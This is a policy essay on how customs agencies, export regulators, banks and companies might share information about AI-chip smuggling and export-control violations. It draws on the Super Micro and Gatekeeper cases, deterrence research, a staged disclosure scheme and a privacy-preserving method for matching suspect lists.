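Data protection laws apply when a record identifies a person. A company's name usually isn't personal data, but its director's name and passport number are. EU police need a legal basis for sending such data to another country, such as binding safeguards or an EU decision that the country protects data adequately, though there are exceptions for particular cases. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers much customs work outside criminal investigations, permits some transfers for important reasons of public interest, and its preamble lists exchanges between customs administrations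 as an example.

The US Privacy Act protects records about American citizens and permanent residents, but agencies can disclose these records for "routine uses" that they have announced in advance. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974* (2015) sets out those uses for the export records that US customs holds. The department may give these records to foreign agencies when it believes the records would help enforce civil or criminal law, or when they may help counter a threat to national or international security. In 2023 the department also exempted the records from parts of the act. Agencies commonly use these exemptions to keep suspects from finding out about an investigation.

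### The sender's control over reuse

An agency that receives information from another country usually may not pass it on, or use it for a new purpose, without the sender's consent. Customs agreements and legal assistance treaties contain versions of this restriction, and intelligence services call it the third-party rule. If Canada gives BIS the name of a suspect reseller, BIS can't forward it to Singapore until Canada agrees.

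The agency sending information can approve some uses in advance. For example, it can let customs officers use a name to choose which boxes to inspect, but not as evidence in court. Without such conditions, many agencies would share much less, because one careless partner could expose an informant. But the conditions cause delays, which are a particular problem when a shipment passes through three countries in a week.

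Double counting is a less obvious problem. If the United States and Australia both warn Singapore about a company, Singapore may think it has two independent warnings, even if both come from the same Canadian report, which neither country was free to mention.

### A worked inquiry

Suppose customs officers at a Southeast Asian airport are holding a box from Texas declared as "computer parts", and they want to know whether it left the United States under the same description. The American export filing described the contents as "adapter modules". The officers' government has a customs mutual assistance agreement with the United States.

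The officers can start by asking the companies for records. The exporter may send them the invoice, the loading document and the ITN, but not the filing, even if the filing would prove that the exporter was honest. The ITN doesn't reveal how the filing describes the goods, but it shows that the filing exists and helps American officials find it quickly.

They then send the ITN, the waybill number and photographs of the box to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). An American officer looks up the filing and sees the words "adapter modules". Whether that officer may reply depends on which record the answer comes from:

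| Record | Can the foreign customs service have it? |
|---|---|
| Invoice, loading document and ITN | Yes, from the exporter |
| Export filing | Only from the US government, and only with authorisation |
| CBP's own cargo data | Possibly, if the department believes it would help enforce the law |
| BIS licence record | Possibly, though ECRA has no express rule for foreign governments |
| Grand jury material | Only under an exception to Rule 6(e) |

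CBP may be able to avoid the restrictions on the filing by sharing its own data. According to the Department of Homeland Security, the Census Bureau is responsible for export data under one law, while CBP is responsible for similar data under another, which requires it to collect a description of the cargo, the quantity and the parties. The words "adapter modules" could therefore appear in records under both laws. CBP might be able to share its version as a routine use, but that would satisfy only the Privacy Act. CBP's lawyers would still have to decide whether the Census rules protect the same words. Answering only "no, the descriptions differ" would not avoid the problem, because that answer also reveals something about the filing.

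The officers wouldn't need to request some information about sea cargo, because the US government can publish certain details from outbound ship manifests. These include the shipper's name and a general description of the goods, although shippers can request confidentiality for their names and addresses. This box traveled by air, as AI servers often do, so it wouldn't appear in a ship manifest.

CBP can help foreign customs officers without disclosing any records. It can explain how to recognise an Nvidia baseboard, or ask them to inspect a shipment. BIS can tell them which chips need a licence, because those rules are public. If the officers open the shipment and find H100s, they have their own evidence, which American secrecy rules don't restrict.

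Licence records may now be more useful because of the five-country rule of November 2026. For a shipment of H100s to one of those countries, BIS should have either a licence or, if the recipient is headquartered in the US, a report from the exporter. If it has neither, something is probably wrong, regardless of the description on the filing.

If CBP gets permission to answer, the officers can use the reply to justify a search if the conditions on it allow that, but they may need a certified copy through a legal assistance treaty before a prosecutor can use it in court. They would also need American consent to forward the reply to the country that was the box's next destination. If an American investigation is under way, CBP may postpone the answer or ask the officers to let the box continue under surveillance.

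A mismatch between the descriptions would be weaker evidence than it seems, because one honest forwarder could call a board an "adapter module" and another could call the same board a "computer part". Matching descriptions would not have cleared the shipment either. How useful the reply is depends on what the officers find in the box.

### What agencies tell companies and the public

Most chips pass through private companies before any customs officer sees them, so agencies also send warnings to sellers, forwarders and banks. The most open way to share a company's name is to put it on BIS's Entity List, which any seller or foreign customs service can check without requesting a confidential file. The company can see the listing too, which is one reason to delay it if investigators are still watching the company.

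When BIS lists a company, smugglers can switch to another company name. In 2024 BIS tried to make this harder by listing addresses for the first time, starting with 16 in Hong Kong and Turkey. These addresses housed hundreds of shell companies, which BIS says had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia. A new shell company at a listed address faces the restriction as soon as it opens. Listing addresses should work best against companies that exist mainly on paper.

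BIS can also warn a seller privately. In 2024 it sent US companies more than 40 "red flag" and "supplier list" letters, which identified foreign parties that posed a risk of diversion. An "is informed" letter is stronger because it imposes a licence requirement on the recipient. BIS used one in April 2025 to make Nvidia apply for licences to sell the H20 to China. A private letter avoids a public accusation, but a competitor that didn't receive it may still sell to the same customer.

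Public guidance reaches more companies but names fewer suspects. In May 2025, BIS published common diversion tactics and red flags, including warning signs for data centres and cloud providers, according to Morrison Foerster. It has also issued advice for freight forwarders and publishes *Don't Let This Happen to You!*, a collection of past cases. The E5 and the G7 have each published joint guidance on Russian evasion, so companies in several countries get the same warnings.

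Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS give accredited private auditors secure access to the relevant export filings, so they could compare a data centre's inventory with what exporters had declared. No such accreditation system exists yet, and the Commerce Department would have to comply with the confidentiality rules when granting access.

Banks can see who paid for a shipment, which customs officers usually can't. The Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, began issuing joint alerts with BIS in June 2022, at first about Russia. The alerts list warning signs and give banks a key term to put in their suspicious activity reports, so that investigators can find the relevant ones. FinCEN said in September 2023 that the reports filed under the Russia alerts covered nearly $1 billion in transactions. That November, FinCEN and BIS added a key term for export-control evasion elsewhere in the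 world.

These reports could help detect chip smuggling, since unexplained payments from Hong Kong or mainland China appear in several of the American cases. But a reported transaction is only suspicious, so $1 billion in reported transactions doesn't necessarily mean $1 billion in smuggling. US law also forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a report, so a server builder may never learn that its customer's bank had doubts about an order.

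## The argument for sharing violation details and outcomes

A server builder that never hears of a bank's doubts about a customer may go on selling to it, and so may the builder's competitors. The argument for telling companies more, and for telling customs officers in other countries more, has five premises:

1. Each agency sees only part of a diversion route.
2. Another agency often holds the missing part.
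3. An agency that receives the missing part detects, prevents or deters more diversion.
4. Agencies can limit disclosure so that it does not expose open investigations or sources.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

If all five premises are true, agencies should share more than they do now about violations and how cases ended. The evidence is good for the first premise and fair for the second. The evidence for the third comes mostly from other fields. Whether the last two are true depends on who receives which information and when.

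### What each agency can see

In March 2025, reporters asked K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, about servers that three men had allegedly obtained by fraud. The servers had gone to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said, according to a transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for more information.

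American investigators have the opposite problem, because a US export filing covers only the first leg of a shipment's route. They can sometimes build a case without records of the later legs. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents found many of the chips in New Jersey before they left the country, and most of the known evidence came from American warehouses, filings and messages. The first premise holds best for goods that are already abroad.

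It is less certain that another agency has the missing part. C4ADS says China exploits gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. C4ADS, a non-profit, joined records from several countries, so customs services should be able to do the same. But some of the missing information is in no government's files. Malaysia doesn't make data centres disclose their end users, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly coordinated on encrypted messaging apps. Chinese customs may have a record of the final leg, but it has little reason to help enforce American controls. Governments don't seem to publish how often their requests for chip records turn up anything useful, so the evidence for "often" in the second premise is a handful of cases.

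### Whether shared information changes results

No one appears to have measured whether sharing information reduces chip diversion. One of the better tests of the general idea was in Cardiff, Wales. Hospital staff there asked people injured in violence where and how it happened, and passed the answers, without names, to the police and city council. The police then changed their patrols. *Effectiveness of anonymised information sharing* (Florence, Shepherd and colleagues, 2011) compared Cardiff with 14 similar cities. Hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five a month per 100,000 people in Cardiff and rose from five to eight in the other cities.

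Financial intelligence has a less encouraging record. Banks in the European Union send governments many reports of suspicious transactions, but Europol found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of them further.

The difference may be how specific the information was. The Cardiff police learned about particular places and could move patrols, while a bank often reports little more than that a payment looked odd. If so, the serial numbers of missing servers or the address of a warehouse would be worth sending to another country. Frequent alerts about unusual purchases would mostly add false alarms, unless the recipient could check them against a different kind of evidence.

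The recipient also needs staff and working computers. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Enforcement Should Focus on Preapprovals, Not Blacklists, Researcher Says* (2024) quotes Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), on the bureau's "antiquated systems fielded in the mid-2000s using 1990s technology". Until 2024, BIS staff compared the foreign parties on licence applications with intelligence records by hand. BIS says an automated system now screens all of these parties.

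#### Teaching honest companies

Published outcomes can prevent violations by companies that want to obey the law but misread it. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, reviewed BIS's penalties from early 2026, nearly all for sales to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Coastal PVA Technology, a California company with no formal export compliance policy, told BIS it had not known that it needed a licence to sell chipmaking brushes to SMIC.

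Applied Materials partly assembled machines in the United States, finished them in South Korea and concluded that US export controls no longer applied because the work abroad had "substantially transformed" them. That test comes from tariff law, and the export rules contain no such exemption. The company settled for $252 million. Exporters with similar production lines can learn from the settlement why this argument fails, which they could not learn from a press release that gave only the size of the penalty.

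Smugglers already know that they need a licence, so publishing outcomes can affect them only through deterrence or by making other people more watchful.

#### Deterrence by publicity

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) offers good evidence that publicity can deter violations. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about penalties above a certain size. Johnson compared the effects of penalties just above and just below that threshold. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

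The employers in Johnson's study had reputations and fixed addresses, whereas a front company can close the week after its name appears in the news. Server builders and big distributors are more like those employers, so publicity probably does more to make sellers careful than to deter smugglers.

The Super Micro case offers two direct but anecdotal tests of whether news of enforcement deters violations. Fortune (2026), citing the March indictment, reports that in March 2025 an executive who was discussing orders with Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder, sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. "I'm very concerned Wally," the executive wrote. Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests. Liaw replied with a string of sobbing emojis and, according to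 the indictment, carried on.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and people deterred by such news never appear in an indictment, so we can't tell from the messages how common his alleged reaction is. But the news did reach someone it should have deterred. He seems to have taken a regulatory deadline more seriously, since he had earlier urged the executive to move fast "before May 13", close to the date when exporters expected new licence requirements to begin.

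#### What BIS's figures can prove

BIS presents its results for 2025 as "restoring the power of deterrence". Its annual report gives these totals for the two calendar years:

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| All penalties | About $16 million | About $324 million |
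| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

Total penalties rose about twentyfold (BIS says 18-fold), but a few large cases can greatly affect the total. Administrative penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, including a $95 million penalty that BIS imposed on Cadence, which makes chip-design tools. Without that penalty, they would have risen only to about $13 million. The report gives the $108 million figure for both calendar year 2025 and fiscal year 2025, which ended three months earlier, so one of the labels may be wrong.

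These totals are not specific to chips either. The criminal cases in the report include people convicted over heroin, cocaine, firearms and stolen vehicles. One man who filed false export information for a vehicle-smuggling operation got six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine. That offence carries up to five years in prison, and Alan Hao Hsu apparently admitted the same one in Gatekeeper. Actual sentences might frighten a would-be smuggler less than the maximums in press releases do.

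The 45% rise in indictments is less sensitive to a single case, but it doesn't show what happened to the number of violations. In simplified form:

$$\text{indictments} = \text{violations} \times \text{chance that a violation leads to an indictment}$$

If there were 1,120 violations in 2024, the chance of an indictment was 10%. The 162 indictments of 2025 could then mean 1,080 violations and a 15% chance, which would look like successful deterrence. They could also mean 1,620 violations at the same 10%, or 3,240 at 5%, and in both cases more violations would have gone without an indictment than in 2024. Prosecutors announced another large case in October 2026, over servers worth more than $300 million, but that could not show whether deterrence was working either.

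The figures show that BIS imposed larger penalties and that investigators produced more indictments, but to show deterrence, BIS would need a measure that doesn't depend on how hard investigators look. If it picked some end-use checks at random each year and published the share in which chips were missing, a falling share would be evidence of deterrence. Chip prices on the Chinese black market would also help, since better enforcement ought to raise them, although shortages can do that too.

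Criminologists generally find that a higher chance of punishment deters more than a harsher penalty does. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist wrote that chip smuggling "has rarely resulted in criminal or civil penalties". The size of the penalty still matters to large companies. Applied Materials had feared that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk. Its $252 million penalty, a statutory maximum, was about a quarter of that, and a company weighing only the money might risk such a penalty.

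#### Smugglers who change routes

If agencies share details of one route, smugglers can move to another. *From Reaction to Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says smuggling networks disappear and re-emerge faster than enforcement agencies can deal with them. It adds that chip controls can at best raise China's costs for a while.

A temporary effect can still be large. In 1995, US authorities cut off two big suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. According to Dobkin and Nicosia's *The War on Drugs* (2009), the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. The price returned to normal within four months, but purity took about eighteen. AI chips lose much of their advantage when newer chips come out, so delaying a large order by a year would be worth more than it first appears.

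Barath Harithas, a former Singaporean diplomat who wrote the CSIS essay, draws a different conclusion from smugglers' flexibility. His earlier study, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (2024), argues that tracing chips becomes impractical once they have left the first port. He would rather let only approved sellers and logistics companies handle them. Malaysia's airport seizure in October 2026 suggests that he is too pessimistic about transit countries. Approval also wouldn't have solved the problem in the Super Micro case, since any such scheme would surely have approved a leading server builder. Other agencies would still need to tell whoever ran the scheme when an approved company began to look suspicious.

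### Whether agencies can limit disclosure

Most of the objections are to the fourth premise. Agencies can disclose some information during an investigation. Shanmugam told reporters where the servers had gone and that he suspected someone had lied about their final destination, but said he could not reveal much more because the inquiry was still open, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025).

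General warnings can be safe to publish even during an active operation. On 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance to industry on how to prevent the diversion of AI chips. The same day, agents in New Jersey took away the relabelled boxes in Operation Gatekeeper. The guidance does not seem to have exposed the operation, since the people waiting for the chips thought a thief had taken them.

#### Warning the suspects

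Details of a particular case are riskier to share, and prosecutors often delay releasing them. They filed the first Super Micro indictment under seal on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, when agents arrested Liaw and Willy Sun in California.

The prosecutors' announcement called the company the "U.S. Manufacturer", its customer "Company-1" and a middleman "Broker-1", but these labels hid very little. Supermicro said the same day that the case concerned people associated with it. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also published surveillance pictures with Broker-1 circled in white, so he could learn from the press release that investigators had him on camera. Labels hide people's identities from strangers, but people who took part in the events will still recognise themselves.

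Nearly nine months passed before the second indictment. In that time, prosecutors secured Sun's guilty plea, charged Shuwei Shao and named Megaspeed. Publishing a good deal about the scheme did not stop the investigation from growing. It may have helped, since a defendant who sees strong evidence against him has a reason to plead guilty. However, no public record shows that Sun's plea led prosecutors to Shao.

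The losses would be harder to see. Shao is a fugitive, and nobody outside the investigation can tell whether agents had a chance to arrest him before March. Others may have deleted messages or moved servers. Prosecutors also chose what to publish and left Megaspeed out of their first announcement. The nine months are therefore evidence only about selective publication in a single case.

BIS officers had visited Megaspeed in June 2025, so withholding the company's name could not have hidden the government's interest from it. Newspapers had also reported on the company, and C4ADS examined its ownership in September 2026. Secrecy could still protect the content of the evidence, such as whose messages investigators had read.

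#### Teaching imitators

The allegation that the defendants filled a warehouse with replica servers is now public. A smuggler could copy the idea, but would need thousands of replicas and an inspector who hadn't heard of the case. Inspectors who have heard of it know to switch the machines on. When a trick depends on surprise, publishing it probably helps inspectors more than smugglers.

There is less reason to share investigators' own methods. Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions* describes a covert method US agencies used to follow chips. Honest sellers can do little with such news, but smugglers can learn from it what to look for. Agencies can publish the warning signs of a scheme without revealing how they found it, which checks they seldom make, or the value at which an order attracts attention.

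#### Leaks and corruption

A partner agency may leak shared information through carelessness or because an officer takes bribes. Harithas points out that customs officers in poorer countries often earn little, which makes them easier to corrupt. The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to the agencies that send the information. Oreskovic noted that on the day of the second indictment, the New York Times ran a story on Megaspeed that cited US intelligence sources.

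The sender can reduce the damage from a leak by giving sensitive details to named officers instead of whole agencies, and by starting with information whose exposure it could tolerate. An officer with a list of serial numbers knows what to look for without learning who is under suspicion, although a corrupt officer could still warn the owner of those machines.

The same CSIS study proposes regional units, each with two to four American specialists and customs officers on secondment from partner countries. An airport officer who saw a suspicious shipment could immediately ask the unit for advice. The unit would also send its findings to member countries. Its staff would need security clearances and would turn intelligence into a "redacted, yet actionable" form that ordinary customs officers could use. Harithas based the idea partly on a specialist Dutch customs team that enforces export controls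 and can demand records from companies.

The main attraction of a small unit is that its officers could gain experience from a whole region's cases. Harithas notes that even Germany handles only a double-digit number of criminal export-control cases a year, so most customs officers will never see one. Officers seconded to the unit would also know their own country's forms, ports and habits, which specialists from Washington would not.

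The unit's two to four specialists can't take calls from every airport in Southeast Asia at all hours, and clearing foreign officers to read US intelligence could take a long time. The unit wouldn't change any country's secrecy laws. Partner governments would also have to lend good people to work that earns them no revenue, though customs services have traditionally focused on imports and duties. The proposal is cheap enough to try in one region, and the host country could judge it by whether its officers called the unit.

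#### Harm to uncharged companies

Super Micro's shares plunged after its co-founder was charged with smuggling in March 2026, even though the company was not a defendant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* (Prior, 2026) reports that the shares fell another 4.8% one afternoon in August, when Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over an alleged server export scheme. Investors may have had good reasons to worry about a company whose controls had allegedly failed. But a small reseller whose only mistake was to deal with the wrong customer could lose its bank and suppliers in the same way.

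When the United States and its partners formed the Export Enforcement Five, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed "public identification of diversionary actors" among the outcomes it wanted, alongside detentions and penalties. If naming a company publicly works as a penalty, agencies should first have enough evidence to justify one. When they share a name privately, they can say how strong the evidence is and whether the company is a suspect, a witness or a possible victim. They can also set the warning to expire on a given date unless someone renews it.

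#### Trade secrets

A foreign customs officer can usually identify a shipment from the model, quantity, serial numbers and consignee in the export filing, and often doesn't need commercially sensitive details such as prices. When the price would expose a false description, the sending agency can say that the goods cost far more than the declared product should, without giving the figure. Some risk remains if the receiving government owns companies that compete with the exporter. In that case, it makes sense to keep the information inside the customs service and forbid other uses.

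### Checking for a match without showing the file

Two agencies may investigate the same company without knowing it, as American and Singaporean officials apparently did with Megaspeed. One could then raid an office that the other is secretly watching. Drug investigators in the United States guard against this with deconfliction systems. An officer logs a target, or the time and place of a planned operation, and if another agency's entry overlaps, the system puts the two agencies in touch.

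Agencies may not want to reveal their lists of suspects to other countries. Financial intelligence units in the European Union have used a system that compares disguised versions of their records and reports only whether there is a match. Disguising the names with two secret numbers is better than scrambling them with a standard formula, because an officer could use that formula to scramble every company name in a public register and look for the same results.

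Suppose that agency A holds the secret number *a* and agency B holds *b*. They agree on a large prime number *p* and a public formula *H* that turns a company's registration number *x* into another number. Agency A raises *H(x)* to the power *a* and sends the result, which agency B then raises to the power *b*. Agency B does the same with its own list, in the opposite order. If both lists contain the company, the final values agree:

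$$\left(H(x)^a\right)^b \equiv \left(H(x)^b\right)^a \pmod p$$

With suitable numbers, neither agency can feasibly recover the original entries from the other's disguised ones. The agencies learn only which companies are on both lists and roughly how long the lists are. Each can then decide whether to open its file.

The method works best with registration or serial numbers, because a company's name can have several spellings. A match is weak evidence of guilt, since one agency might list the company as a victim. A corrupt official could search for a friend's company to find out whether anyone was watching it. Agencies can make this harder by limiting the number of searches, recording who made them, and sending each match to a small team instead of the person who searched.

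### Weighing the gain against the cost

Sharing a piece of information is worthwhile if:

$$q \times G > r \times L + C$$

Here *q* is the chance that the recipient uses the information successfully, and *G* is the value of that success. Disclosure has a chance *r* of spoiling an investigation, which would cause a loss *L*, and preparing and handling the information costs *C*.

In a hypothetical example, investigators are looking for ten missing servers worth $3 million and would value the wider case at $20 million. These numbers and the probabilities below are invented.

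| Who receives the serial numbers, and when | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted customs team, before arrests | 20% of $3 million = $0.6 million | 2% of $20 million + $50,000 = $0.45 million |
| Every server dealer in the region, before arrests | 25% of $3 million = $0.75 million | 30% of $20 million + $50,000 = $6.05 million |
| Every server dealer in the region, after arrests | 25% of $3 million = $0.75 million | 30% of $1 million + $50,000 = $0.35 million |

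The list is worth sending to one team early and to hundreds of dealers later, because by then arrests have cut the remaining loss from $20 million to $1 million. The result is sensitive to the guesses. If the customs team had a 5% chance of leaking the list instead of 2%, the first disclosure would cost more than it gained.

Money is also a poor measure. The controls are meant to protect national security, so *G* could be much larger than the price of the servers, and an informant's safety could make *L* large enough to rule out disclosure. No agency has published estimates of *q* or *r*, so the fifth premise has to be judged for each kind of disclosure. It is easy to accept for general warning signs and the outcomes of finished cases, but much harder for suspects' names in an open case, unless the recipient can act quickly and has proved discreet.

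### One seizure in three stages

Suppose that customs officers in a transit country open a shipment with a false description and find ten AI servers. The papers name a forwarder, a buyer and the next consignee. If the law permits, the officers could release what they know in stages:

| Stage | Partner agencies | Companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before arrests | Serial numbers and the names on the papers, to named officers on the route, for inspections only; a matching search elsewhere | Serial numbers to the manufacturer, if investigators trust the people who will see them; general warning signs to others | Nothing about the case, or only the fact of the seizure if it is already known |
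| After charges | The charging document, the method, and names of uncharged suspects under strict conditions | Names of those charged, and the warning signs that sellers could have noticed | The charges, clearly marked as allegations, without the names of uncharged companies where possible |
| After judgment | The result for each party, and which checks worked or failed | A detailed case study of what the seller missed | The judgment and penalty, with corrections to earlier statements |

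Sources, informants, trade secrets and the values that trigger a check stay out of the public and company columns at every stage.

Investigators need to be careful when contacting the manufacturer. It can trace the sale faster than any agency, but one of its own managers might be involved. In the Super Micro case, a question to the company about Company-1 could have reached Liaw, who sat on Super Micro's board. Investigators could instead approach a single lawyer or compliance officer, or get the sales record from the chip designer.

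Until the information is released, companies can't use it to recognize similar schemes. In Gatekeeper, agents seized relabelled chips in May 2025, but the public didn't learn about the scheme until December. Waiting for judgment can take years, and a defendant who never appears in court can delay it indefinitely. The officers could avoid this by reviewing each restriction at fixed intervals, such as every six months, and releasing the information unless an investigator gives a current reason to withhold it. They could release the method even earlier if it appears in several cases, because it would no longer identify a single investigation.

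The three stages assume that someone faces charges, but many inquiries end without any. BIS issued 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, compared with 53 completed administrative cases. Its annual report gives the number of letters but no other information about them. If the buyer of the ten servers turns out to be honest, the officers should tell everyone who received its name. Otherwise, inspectors at an airport two countries away may keep opening its boxes for years.
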